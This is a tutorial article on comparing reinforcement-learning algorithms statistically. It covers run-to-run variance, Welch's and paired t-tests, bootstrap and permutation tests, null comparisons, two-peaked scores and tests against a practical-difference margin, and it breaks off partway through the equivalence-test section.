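# Comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms across many settings: significance tests with a practical-difference margin, and how noise gets mistaken for a pattern

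## What a comparison of two learning algorithms measures

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a maze, a video game, a simulated robot or a set of programming tasks. After each action, it observes a new state and receives a number called the reward. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ slightly below one. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called its policy, which a learning algorithm adjusts from experience to raise the expected return.

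Papers that propose a new algorithm usually train it and an older one, then compare their scores. But an algorithm trained twice rarely gets the same score both times. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) liken an agent to a single laboratory rat and an algorithm to the rat's subspecies. To learn how well a subspecies learns mazes, a researcher has to watch several rats and work out how much of their performance is due to the subspecies and how much to differences between individual rats.

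### Runs, seeds, settings and scores

Patterson and colleagues also give a small example, a simulated maze. The agent earns a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before it, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. An agent that needs 15 steps gets a return of $0.99^{15} \approx 0.86$, one that needs 17 steps gets 0.84, and one that needs 200 steps gets 0.13. The first agent they trained found the goal by accident, took a very long time to finish its next episode, and ended up close to the best possible return. Its average return over all of its training was 0.827.

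That 0.827 is a score. A run is one complete training from scratch, which yields one score. The seed is the number that starts a run's random generator, and different seeds give different runs. A setting is one environment or one combination of environment parameters, such as a maze or the same maze with a slippery floor. An algorithm includes its hyperparameters, the quantities a researcher fixes in advance, such as the learning rate, so changing the learning rate makes a different algorithm.

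Patterson and colleagues ran one algorithm thirty times in the maze and got thirty different learning curves, with a wide spread between the best and the worst. An algorithm therefore has a distribution of scores in a setting, and finding the true mean of that distribution would take infinitely many runs. The gap between two algorithms is the difference between their true means in a setting. A researcher sees only the observed gap, which is the difference between their averages over a handful of runs and can have the opposite sign from the gap. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) illustrates this with two overlapping bell curves, where the worse algorithm has the higher average over three runs.

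### The statistical vocabulary

Suppose that algorithm A scores 0.83, 0.79, 0.82, 0.71 and 0.80 in five runs of the maze, and algorithm B scores 0.78, 0.70, 0.82, 0.66 and 0.79. (The numbers are invented.) The means are 0.79 and 0.75, so the observed gap is 0.04.

The **standard deviation** is the typical distance of a single run from the mean. It is the square root of the variance, which is the sum of the squared distances from the mean divided by one less than the number of runs. Here it is 0.047 for A and 0.067 for B. It describes how much an algorithm's results vary between runs, so adding runs improves the estimate but does not make it smaller.

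The **standard error** is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that comes from having finitely many runs. For a mean, it equals the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of runs, which gives 0.021 for A and 0.030 for B. The standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{0.021^2 + 0.030^2} \approx 0.037$. Halving a standard error takes four times as many runs. An observed gap of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.037 is weak evidence of a true difference between A and B.

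A **95% confidence interval** extends a certain number of standard errors on each side of the estimate. If the scores follow a bell curve, that number is about 4.3 with three runs, 2.8 with five and 2.3 with ten, and it falls towards 1.96 as runs accumulate. The interval for A's mean is 0.73 to 0.85, and the interval for the gap is about −0.05 to 0.13. The 95% means that if many researchers each did the experiment and computed an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Published learning curves often have a shaded band, and it is worth checking what the band shows, because with five runs a 95% interval is nearly three times as wide as a band of one standard error on each side.

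A significance test starts from a **null hypothesis**, usually that the true gap is exactly zero. The **p-value** is the probability of observing a gap at least as large as the measured one if the null hypothesis were true. In the example, a t-test (explained in the next section) gives p ≈ 0.31. If the two algorithms had equal true means, about 31 of every 100 such experiments would show a gap of 0.04 or more in either direction. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the algorithms are equal.

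Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis when p falls below 0.05. If the true gap is zero, they will still report a difference one time in twenty, which is a **false positive**. A **false negative** is a failure to detect a gap that exists. **Power** is the probability of detecting a gap of a stated size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. The maze experiment has far less power than that. If the true gap were 0.04 and the standard deviations were as above, five runs of each algorithm would produce p < 0.05 only about one time in six. The p-value of 0.31 therefore mostly reflects how little data there is, and is hardly any evidence that A and B are equally good.

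All of this concerns means, and a mean can fail to describe any individual agent. Patterson and colleagues used DQN, a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train 1,000 agents on a task in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill. Most agents ended near a return of −450 and a minority near −250, while the mean was about −425.

### Why two runs of the same algorithm differ

Some of the randomness is there by design. The neural network starts from random weights, and the agent explores by taking random actions some of the time. Many algorithms store past experience and learn from random samples of it, called minibatches. The environment may also have chance events of its own. The hardware can add randomness that nobody intended. A graphics processor (GPU) may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and because it rounds as it goes, the order changes the last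 digits of the result.

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these sources separately. They built a version of DQN in which they controlled every source of randomness, so that repeated runs on the video game Breakout were identical. They then reintroduced the sources one at a time, with five runs for each.

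| Only source of randomness | Standard deviation of the final score, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Minibatch sampling | 7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 12% |
| Exploration | 17% |
| Environment | 38% |
| Initial weights | 44% |

Five runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, so the order of the rows is uncertain. Nagarajan and colleagues could distinguish the effect of initial weights from that of GPU arithmetic only at a lenient significance level of 0.1, and could not distinguish it from the effect of exploration at all. When they used each run's best score instead of its final one, the figure for minibatch sampling rose from 7% to 21% because of a single outlying run. Still, any one of the sources was enough to make the runs diverge.

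This happens because an agent produces its own training data. At first, a difference in the last digit of a weight doesn't change the agent's actions. In the GPU group, it took tens of thousands of steps to change one. Once an action changes, the two agents see different data, learn different things and act even more differently.

Work from 2026 suggests that the 12% for hardware was, if anything, low. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026), a study of portfolio selection with PPO, repeated one configuration with one seed on one device. The returns in excess of the market benchmark ran from −83% to +307%, which covers 70% of the range that 100 different seeds produced. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes language-model training runs that differed only in how the computer grouped its sums. The updates would have been the same in exact arithmetic, but the resulting models behaved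 differently. Repeating the identical configuration, however, reproduced the result bit for bit in all five cases. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) also got identical weights when he repeated six runs on a laptop CPU.

Whether a seed fully determines a run therefore depends on the machine and the software, which is one reason to count runs rather than seeds. Doing the arithmetic in a fixed order makes a seed's results repeatable, which helps in finding bugs but slows the run somewhat. It doesn't reduce the variation between seeds, which a comparison of algorithms has to account for.

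### Training noise and evaluation noise

Evaluation after training adds another source of randomness. The researcher scores a trained agent by letting it play some episodes, and the results depend partly on where the agent starts and which actions it samples from its policy. The same weights can therefore get different scores when evaluated twice.

Reveron-Fonseca separated the two kinds of noise. He trained a network with memory and a smaller one without it to find a ball in small grid worlds, with 30 runs of each. He scored every run on 64 test maps, then replayed each finished agent three more times. The network with memory scored 25 percentage points higher. Evaluation luck accounted for 16% of the variance between runs for the network with memory and 37% for the one without. Most of the variance in final success arose because some runs had produced better agents than others.

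Evaluation luck, however, made up 76% of the variance in a yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had "acquired" the task, which depends on a threshold in the learning curve. Replaying the same saved agents changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. The noise in a score therefore depends on the score's definition as well as on the algorithm.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of noise have different remedies. With $n$ runs and $k$ evaluation episodes per run, and leaving aside the difficulty of individual maps, the variance of an average score is

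$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{training}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{evaluation}}}{n\,k}.$$

More episodes shrink only the second term, while more runs shrink both. A researcher with one run of each algorithm and 10,000 evaluation episodes can get a tiny p-value, which is valid evidence about which of the two trained agents is better. It is almost no evidence about the algorithms, because $n$ is still one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, makes the same point about its own test, noting that 200 questions are not 200 independent runs.

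### How researchers noticed the problem

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues gave the demonstration that most later work cites. They trained TRPO, then a leading algorithm, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. They then split the ten runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, one clearly better than the other, and a t-test of the difference gave p = 0.0016.

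The p-value is an average over the whole training curve, so it does not mean what a p-value from a test on ten final scores would mean. Ten runs can also be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and about six of those splits will look significant at the 5% level by construction. The figure therefore shows that five runs can mislead this badly, but not how often they do.

But five runs was normal practice. The supplement to *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* lists the number of runs behind seven well-known papers. Six reported five or fewer, and the seventh gave a range of three to nine, though later authors tend to say that all seven used five or fewer. Two of the seven averaged only their best runs, which is a worse problem than having few runs.

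*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives a second example. It compares two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah, first presented as two algorithms but both produced by the same code, a standard implementation of the algorithm DDPG. One set seems to be ahead, the confidence intervals barely overlap, and a t-test gives p = 0.031. Comparing an algorithm with itself is called a null comparison, and any difference found in one is noise.

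Practice has improved since then, though only slightly in some areas. A 2026 survey, *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations*, gives 5 to 20 runs as the usual range. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports that three runs were too few to determine the ranking of its methods, and uses twenty.

### Three questions that get confused

A sentence such as "A outperforms B" may be an answer to any of these:

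1. Do the algorithms differ in this setting at all?
2. Do they differ by enough to matter?
3. Does the answer change from one setting to another?

An ordinary significance test checks only whether two algorithms differ. Algorithms that work differently almost never have exactly equal true means, so with enough runs the test will nearly always detect a difference. The data cannot determine whether that difference is large enough to matter. For example, Reveron-Fonseca suspected that his network with memory was winning mainly because it could count time steps, so he compared it with a memoryless network of the same size that received the time step as an input. The network with memory still came out ahead by 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 6.0 and p = 0.041 after a correction for multiple tests. The difference was probably real, but it was too small to support his claim about memory,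 because he had written down before the runs that this would take an advantage of at least 15 points. The smallest gap that counts as a practical difference, here 15 points, is called the margin.

The maze example can lead to the opposite mistake, which is to read "no significant difference" as evidence that the choice of algorithm is unimportant. The interval for the gap, −0.05 to 0.13, includes no difference, a large advantage for A and a small advantage for B, so the result doesn't establish whether the gap is large enough to matter.

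Which of two algorithms performs better does change across settings. In experiments by Henderson and colleagues, DDPG averaged 5,037 on HalfCheetah and TRPO averaged 1,255, while on Hopper, a simulated one-legged jumper, TRPO averaged 2,965 and DDPG 1,632. The p-values were 0.002 and 0.033, so noise is an unlikely explanation for the reversal even with five runs. Smaller reversals are much harder to trust, because showing that A wins in one setting and B in another requires comparing two gaps. If each observed gap has the same standard error, the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 times as large. Data that can barely establish a gap in either setting will therefore usually be too weak to show that the gap has changed.

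## Testing for a difference in one setting

The standard way to decide whether two algorithms differ in a single setting is a t-test. It divides the observed gap by its standard error and converts the ratio into a p-value. For reinforcement learning, Colas and colleagues recommend a version called Welch's t-test.

### Welch's t-test step by step

Suppose algorithm 1 has $n_1$ runs with mean $\bar{x}_1$ and standard deviation $s_1$, and algorithm 2 has $n_2$ runs with mean $\bar{x}_2$ and standard deviation $s_2$. The researcher first computes

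$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{n_2}}}.$$

The denominator is the standard error of the gap, so $t$ is the number of standard errors between the observed gap and zero. With a perfectly known standard error, equal algorithms would produce a $t$ beyond ±1.96 in 5% of experiments. But the standard error is itself an estimate from a few runs. Sometimes it comes out far too small by chance, and $t$ is then large even though the true gap is zero. The t-distribution allows for this by having heavier tails than the bell curve. How heavy they are depends on a number called the degrees of freedom, which the Welch–Satterthwaite formula approximates:

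$$\nu \approx \frac{\left(\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{n_2}\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_1^2/n_1)^2}{n_1-1} + \dfrac{(s_2^2/n_2)^2}{n_2-1}}.$$

With five runs of each algorithm, $\nu$ is 8 if the two standard deviations are equal. It falls towards 4 as one standard deviation becomes much larger than the other, because the standard error then depends almost entirely on five runs instead of ten. The p-value is the share of the t-distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom that lies further from zero, in either direction, than the observed $t$.

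The ordinary (Student's) t-test assumes that both algorithms have the same true standard deviation and pools all the runs to estimate it. In an invented example where this goes badly wrong, one algorithm has 20 runs and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has 5 runs and a standard deviation of 3. The true standard error of the gap is 1.36, but pooling gives about 0.77 because most of the runs come from the less variable algorithm. If the two algorithms were equally good, the test would give a false positive about a quarter of the time.

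With equal numbers of runs, the two tests give the same $t$ and differ only in the degrees of freedom, so unequal standard deviations distort Student's test much less. Welch's test also loses little power. In simulations with bell-shaped scores and a true gap of two standard deviations, Colas and colleagues found in 2019 that Student's test detected the gap 47% of the time with three runs per algorithm and Welch's 37%. With five runs the figures were 79% and 77%, and with ten there was no real difference. Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017), in *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test*, argue that researchers should use Welch's test from the start, because first testing whether the standard deviations differ and choosing a t-test accordingly often leads to the wrong choice.

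### Two variants of DDPG

In their 2018 paper, Colas and colleagues compare two variants of DDPG on HalfCheetah. One explores by adding noise to the agent's actions, the other by adding it to the weights of the agent's network. They ran each variant five times, then repeated the comparison with ten runs. The table gives their means and standard deviations, along with the test recomputed from those figures.

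| | 5 runs each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, noise in the actions | 3,523 | 3,690 |
| Mean, noise in the weights | 4,905 | 5,323 |
| Standard deviations, in the same order | 1,341 and 990 | 1,086 and 1,454 |
| Observed gap | 1,382 | 1,633 |
| Standard error of the gap | 745 | 574 |
| $t$ | 1.85 | 2.85 |
| Degrees of freedom | 7.4 | 16.7 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| 95% interval for the gap | −360 to 3,130 | 420 to 2,850 |

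With five runs, the second variant scored 39% higher than the first, but the difference was not significant. The interval included both a small advantage for the first variant and a score for the second nearly twice that of the first. With ten runs, the interval excluded zero, but the size of the difference was still very uncertain. The standard deviations were no steadier than the means, since the variant with the larger standard deviation over five runs had the smaller one over ten.

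The paper reports p = 0.0037 for the ten-run comparison, but its rounded means and standard deviations give 0.011, or 0.0056 for a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in a direction the researcher chose in advance. All three values are below the usual significance level of 0.05, but 0.011 is above the 0.01 level that Colas and colleagues later recommended for doubtful cases.

In a similar, more recent comparison, *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) tested a new training method against four baselines in a noisy environment called Normals. A test on five seeds found no significant difference, while one on fifteen gave p < 0.002 against every baseline. A simulation based on the original five seeds suggests that five were too few to detect a difference reliably. If the baselines' worst-case errors were really 1.5 times as large as the new method's, the test would have detected this 33%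 of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen.

### Testing an algorithm against itself

In both of these cases, five runs missed a real difference, but five runs can also suggest a difference that doesn't exist. In the false alarm described earlier, Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs from the same DDPG code. The calculations were correct, yet Welch's test gave p = 0.031, and a second method, the bootstrap, also indicated a difference, putting it between 259 and 1,564.

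Colas and colleagues suspected that such false alarms happen more often than the stated 5%, so they used null comparisons to measure the actual rate. They took 42 runs of the DDPG variant with noisy actions, drew two groups of $N$ runs at random and tested one against the other. They repeated this many times for every $N$ from 2 to 21. All the runs came from the same algorithm, so every significant result was a false positive, and the share of such results estimated the test's actual false-positive rate.

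With fewer than ten runs per group, the bootstrap's false-positive rate was about 10%, twice the intended 5%. The rate for Welch's test was closer to 5% but still above it when $N$ was small. The authors thought this might be because the 42 scores seemed to form two clusters instead of a single bell curve.

The bootstrap fails because its intervals are too narrow when there are few runs. It draws new samples from the observed scores, with replacement, computes the gap for each, and takes the middle 95% of the results as its interval. Five scores usually understate how much an algorithm varies. Welch's test compensates by using the t-distribution, which has heavier tails, but the bootstrap has no similar correction. With five runs per algorithm, its interval is typically about a quarter narrower than Welch's.

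Any researcher with a few dozen runs of a baseline can do the same check. It also gives a sense of how large a score gap noise can produce. If the true standard deviation on HalfCheetah is about 1,200, roughly the average of the four estimates in the table, then one null comparison in twenty with five runs per group will show a gap of about 1,500 or more. The gap between the two DDPG variants in the first comparison was smaller, at 1,382. The thousands of random splits all reuse the same 42 runs, so if a rare kind of failure is missing from those runs, the check can't show how it would affect the test.

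### Which test to use

In 2019, Colas and colleagues extended this check to six tests. They drew scores from three artificial distributions: a bell curve, a skewed distribution with a long tail of high scores, and one with two peaks. They also trained SAC and TD3, two algorithms for continuous control, 192 times each on HalfCheetah and drew from those scores. Before drawing, they shifted each pair of distributions so that the centres matched, which made every significant result a false positive. They repeated each comparison at least a thousand times, using a significance level of 5%.

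| Test | How it works | When false positives exceeded 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Resamples the observed scores | With any distribution, below about 50 runs |
| Permutation | Shuffles the algorithm labels and counts how often the gap is as large as the observed one | With very few runs; the authors advise at least 10 |
| Mann–Whitney and ranked t-test | Replace the scores by their ranks | When the two distributions differ in shape or spread, often above 10% |
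| Student's and Welch's t-tests | Divide the gap by its standard error | Up to about 10% if a distribution is skewed; slightly above 5% if one has two peaks and there are fewer than 10 runs |

The rank-test results go against the common advice to switch to these tests whenever scores aren't bell-shaped. When one distribution was skewed and the other symmetric, their false-positive rate even rose with the number of runs. A rank test measures how often a run of one algorithm beats a run of the other. That can differ from half the time even when the medians are equal, and more runs make the difference easier to detect. The result is then a false positive about medians, though it correctly shows which algorithm wins more often. Rank tests are therefore unsuitable for a researcher who wants to compare means.

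The verdict on permutation tests is probably too harsh. When two algorithms have identical score distributions, the false-positive rate of a permutation test that counts every relabelling cannot exceed the stated level. Three runs of each algorithm allow only 20 relabellings, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1 and no difference can be significant at the 5% level. The excess false positives that Colas and colleagues found with so few runs therefore likely come from how their code approximated the test or handled ties. *AdaStop* (2023) describes a permutation test that adds runs in batches until a decision is possible, and notes that the limited number of possible p-values can make the true error rate lower than the stated one.

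The authors chose Welch's test because its false-positive rate was always a little lower than Student's and its power was about the same. With five runs and a true gap of one standard deviation, the bootstrap detected the gap 46% of the time, against 27% for Welch's test. This is no advantage, because a test that produces too many false positives also detects more real differences. On the real SAC and TD3 scores, the authors report a small increase in false positives for the ranked t-test and mention none for Welch's. This is mildly reassuring, but it comes from one environment and two algorithms with similar spreads.

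*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats the 2018 null comparison as a warning about one dataset, not as a reason to prefer one test everywhere, though it still presents Welch's test as the better default for small independent samples. De Winter (2025), in the supplementary data for *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test*, found that Welch's test gives too many false positives when scores are skewed and the groups differ in size. Running each algorithm the same number of times can avoid much of that problem.

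Patterson and colleagues go furthest, recommending the bootstrap as the default when there are enough runs. Their example is DQN on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task in which about 5% of runs end with a very low score. Ten runs will include none of these failures about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), and the sample then overstates the mean and understates the spread. The missing failures therefore give a t-test both a wrong difference in means and a standard error that is too small. This is the main reason skewed scores inflate the false-positive rate of Welch's test, and the bootstrap does not protect against it either. In this example, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals.

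With 30 or more runs, the choice between the two methods makes little difference. With five or ten, Welch's test is safer, and it makes sense to require p < 0.01 if the scores look skewed or two-peaked. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026), which is typical of careful recent practice, uses Welch's test on ten independent runs per method because the variances differed and the runs were not paired.

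### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers often train both algorithms with the same list of seeds. If a seed that is lucky for one algorithm tends to be lucky for the other, they can subtract the two scores seed by seed and cancel the shared luck. With $n$ seeds and differences $d_i$, the paired t-test uses

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}, \qquad \nu = n - 1,$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the mean of the differences and $s_d$ their standard deviation. The mean difference equals the observed gap, so pairing changes only the standard error. Its true value is

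$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{n}},$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the true standard deviations and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two algorithms' scores across seeds. If the standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.5 is worth as much as doubling the number of runs, and one of 0.9 as much as having ten times as many.

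*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) studies a simulated economy in which 100 households and a government all learn by reinforcement. It compares governments that could pay a universal basic income with governments that could not, using 22 shared seeds. The correlations between paired runs were high, ranging from 0.68 to 0.99 depending on the government's objective and the outcome measured. When the government aimed at both output and equality, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The paired 95% interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

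Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the simulated economy settles into, and that adding a basic income then makes only local changes. The two governments used the same learning algorithm and hyperparameters and differed by a single extra action, so it is unclear how much of this would carry over to a comparison of two different algorithms.

Evidence from robot-control tasks suggests that sharing a seed may have almost no benefit there. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained pairs of runs that began with the same network weights and initial experience but had independent randomness afterwards, using ten starting points on each of five simulated tasks. The correlation between the two scores in a pair was close to zero, even though both runs used the same algorithm. Nagarajan and colleagues found that initial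 weights alone can produce a large spread, which is consistent with this result. Almost any small difference makes runs diverge, so one source of randomness can produce a large spread on its own but be useless for predicting scores once other sources vary too. In Nagarajan and colleagues' runs, networks with identical initial weights collected different experience almost immediately because early exploration is so random.

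A shared seed can also fail when a program uses a single random generator for everything, as Patterson and colleagues describe. Two agents with networks of different sizes draw different numbers of random values when they set their initial weights. By the time the program chooses a starting position, the two runs' generators are out of step, so the agents start in different places even though both runs use seed 0. Giving the agent and the environment separate generators at least means that both agents face the same starting positions.

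In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) fine-tuned an agent that operates websites and measured the sources of variation in its success rate. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance on each of three tasks, while the random choice of training data accounted for 48% on the hardest one. If the choice of data affected two training methods similarly, giving both the same data would reduce the noise in their comparison far more than giving both the same seed.

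Pairing halves the degrees of freedom, so it slightly weakens the test when the correlation is zero. Sharma's statement that pairing loses nothing in that case is true only of the variance. With five seeds, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side instead of 2.31, so the correlation has to reach about 0.3 before pairing makes the interval narrower. With ten seeds, about 0.15 is enough. *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes* (de Winter, 2013) found that a paired t-test is workable with tiny samples if the correlation within pairs is high. A researcher can estimate the correlation from pilot runs, but should choose between the paired and unpaired tests before seeing the final scores, since trying both and keeping the smaller p-value produces extra false positives.

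Several recent papers replace the paired t-test with a sign-flip test, a permutation test for pairs. If two algorithms are equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so the researcher tries every combination of signs and counts how many give a mean difference at least as far from zero as the observed one. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) does this with seven seeds, which give $2^7 = 128$ combinations and a smallest possible p-value of 2/128, or 0.016. It reports that minimum for one comparison in which its own method did worse than learning from scratch, so the method must have done worse on all seven seeds. With five seeds the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so the test can never be significant at 5%. *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out that the test requires the differences to be symmetric around zero,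 which is a stronger condition than equal means. A few large failures by one algorithm can break that symmetry.

### Scores with two peaks

All of these t-tests compare means, which describe two-peaked scores poorly. Sahu and Pandey trained an agent five times to click a particular filter on a job site, and the runs had success rates of 0.00, 0.24, 0.76, 0.81 and 0.86. The mean is 0.53, but no run scored between 0.24 and 0.76. On their hardest task, they did ten runs and applied Hartigan's dip test, whose null hypothesis is that the distribution has a single peak. The test gave p = 0.07, so two peaks are plausible but not established. They estimate that a single run on that task has about a 30% chance of being in the failing group.

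Bjorck and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 40 runs of a task in which a simulated figure learns to walk. Some runs learned nothing in the first 500 episodes, and most of those never recovered. The remaining runs ended with similar performance. They traced many of the failures to networks that produced extreme outputs early in training, which left almost no signal to learn from. By combining fixes for this and other problems, they cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by a factor of more than three.

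If a fraction $q$ of runs fail, the mean score is

$$\mu = q\,\mu_{\text{fail}} + (1-q)\,\mu_{\text{success}}.$$

One algorithm can therefore have a higher mean return than another because it fails less often or because it does better when it succeeds, and the gap in means doesn't distinguish between the two. Which matters more depends on how people will use the algorithm. Occasional failures are a minor problem for someone who can train several agents and keep the best, but they may decide which algorithm to use when training a single agent on a physical robot. The mean is still the right summary if the goal is a high average return over many trained agents.

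With few runs, plotting every score is the most informative thing a researcher can do. If the scores clearly form two groups, it helps to report the failure rate and the average score of the successful runs separately, using a definition of failure fixed in advance. Comparing failure rates requires many runs, however. If one algorithm fails in five runs out of ten and the other in one out of ten, Fisher's exact test, the usual test for comparing two proportions in small samples, gives p = 0.14.

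Medians and trimmed averages don't solve the problem. The interquartile mean, for example, discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores before averaging, which makes it steadier than the mean. Patterson and colleagues warn against choosing it for a single environment just because it is steadier. They found rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. Some agents learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode, and the interquartile mean leaves those agents out.

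## Testing for a difference large enough to matter

All the tests described so far have a null hypothesis of exactly zero difference, and with enough runs they will reject it for almost any two algorithms. Suppose two variants of DDPG have a standard deviation of about 1,300 on HalfCheetah, as in the ten-run comparison, and their true means differ by 100 points, less than 3% of either score. With ten runs of each, the test would be significant about 5% of the time, hardly more often than if the true means were equal. With 2,600 runs of each, it would be significant about 80% of the time, even though the difference would be no more important.

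*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) compared two simple classification algorithms on a dataset of hepatitis patients. The algorithms' accuracies differed by 0.2 percentage points. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 accuracy measurements and 0.048 with all 100, so the difference became significant with more measurements. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) studied whether language models can tell that someone has altered their internal computation. Ferrara decided against testing for a difference from pure guessing because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, an effect far too small to matter would have been significant.

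The solution is to test the difference against the margin, δ, instead of against zero. Hodges and Lehmann suggested this in 1954, according to *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of Daniël Lakens's online statistics textbook. It became routine in drug approval, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original. The standard method there is a pair of one-sided tests, which Schuirmann published in 1987. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) adapts these tests to training runs.

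Schuirmann's method tests whether a difference is smaller than the margin. In *Testing the hypothesis that treatments have negligible effects*, Murphy and Myors (1999) gave psychologists a test of whether a difference is larger than the margin. This is now called a minimum-effect test.

### Is the gap larger than the margin?

The null hypothesis of a minimum-effect test is that the true gap lies somewhere between −δ and δ. The researcher subtracts the margin from the size of the observed gap before dividing by the standard error:

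$$t = \frac{|\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2| - \delta}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{n_2}}}.$$

The degrees of freedom are the same as in Welch's test. The one-sided p-value is the share of the t-distribution above the observed $t$, and it has to be below 0.025 for an overall significance level of 5%. In the ten-run comparison of the two DDPG variants, the observed gap was 1,633, with a standard error of 574.

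| Margin δ | $t$ | One-sided p-value | Below 0.025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.85 | 0.006 | Yes |
| 500 | 1.97 | 0.033 | No |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 0.14 | No |

This is the ordinary two-sided test when the margin is zero. With a margin of 500, the observed gap of 1,633 narrowly fails the test because it is only about two standard errors above the margin, even though it is more than three times as large.

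The threshold is 0.025 because, if the true gap is inside the margin, the researcher could falsely conclude either that the first algorithm is better by more than δ or that the second one is. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, therefore split the 5% equally between the two sides. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant*, warn that allowing 5% on each side can raise the total error rate to about 10% when the margin is small compared with the noise. When the margin is several standard errors wide, only one of the two mistakes is realistically possible, so the 0.025 threshold is stricter than necessary.

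A researcher who cares about only one direction can use the full 5% threshold to test it. If the DDPG experimenters had written down beforehand that they were testing only whether adding noise to the weights was better by more than 500 points, a p-value of 0.033 would have been enough. Choosing the direction after seeing which variant came out ahead would double the error rate, since either one could have done so.

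A confidence interval gives the same result. The gap is significantly larger than the margin δ if the whole 95% interval lies above δ or below −δ. The DDPG interval runs from 420 to 2,850, so the gap is significantly larger than any margin below 420.

### The two-condition shortcut

A common shortcut is to declare a practical difference when p is below 0.05 and the observed gap is larger than δ. By this rule, the second DDPG variant is better by a practical amount with a margin of either 500 or 1,000. Unlike a minimum-effect test, the shortcut doesn't check whether the true gap could be smaller than the margin. The p-value is only for a test against a gap of zero, and the comparison with δ ignores the noise in the observed gap.

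Suppose the true gap is exactly 500, equal to the margin, so any claim that it exceeds the margin is false. The observed gap will still exceed 500 about half the time, however many runs there are. Requiring p to be below 0.05 blocks most of these false claims when there are few runs, but almost none when there are many, because p is then nearly always below 0.05. If the standard deviations from the ten-run comparison were the true ones, the shortcut would falsely declare a practical difference about 13% of the time with 10 runs of each algorithm, 40% with 40 runs and 50% with 100. The minimum-effect test would do so 2.5% of the time in all three cases.

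The shortcut can also fail when the true gap is below the margin rather than exactly on it. With a true gap of 450 and 100 runs, it makes a false claim 39% of the time, against about 1% for the minimum-effect test. When the true gap is far below the margin, the shortcut is fairly safe, and its error rate falls with more runs. It can serve as a rough filter for choosing which results to follow up, but it has no stated error rate for the claim that a gap exceeds δ.

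The minimum-effect test's low error rate comes with low power. If the true gap were 1,000, twice the margin, a comparison using ten runs of each DDPG variant would pass the test only about 13% of the time.

### Is the gap smaller than the margin?

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least δ in one direction or the other, and rejecting it supports the claim that the algorithms are practically the same. Writing $\hat{\Delta}$ for the observed gap and SE for its standard error, the researcher computes

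$$T_- = \frac{\hat{\Delta} + \delta}{\text{SE}}, \qquad T_+ = \frac{\hat{\Delta} - \delta}{\text{SE}}.$$

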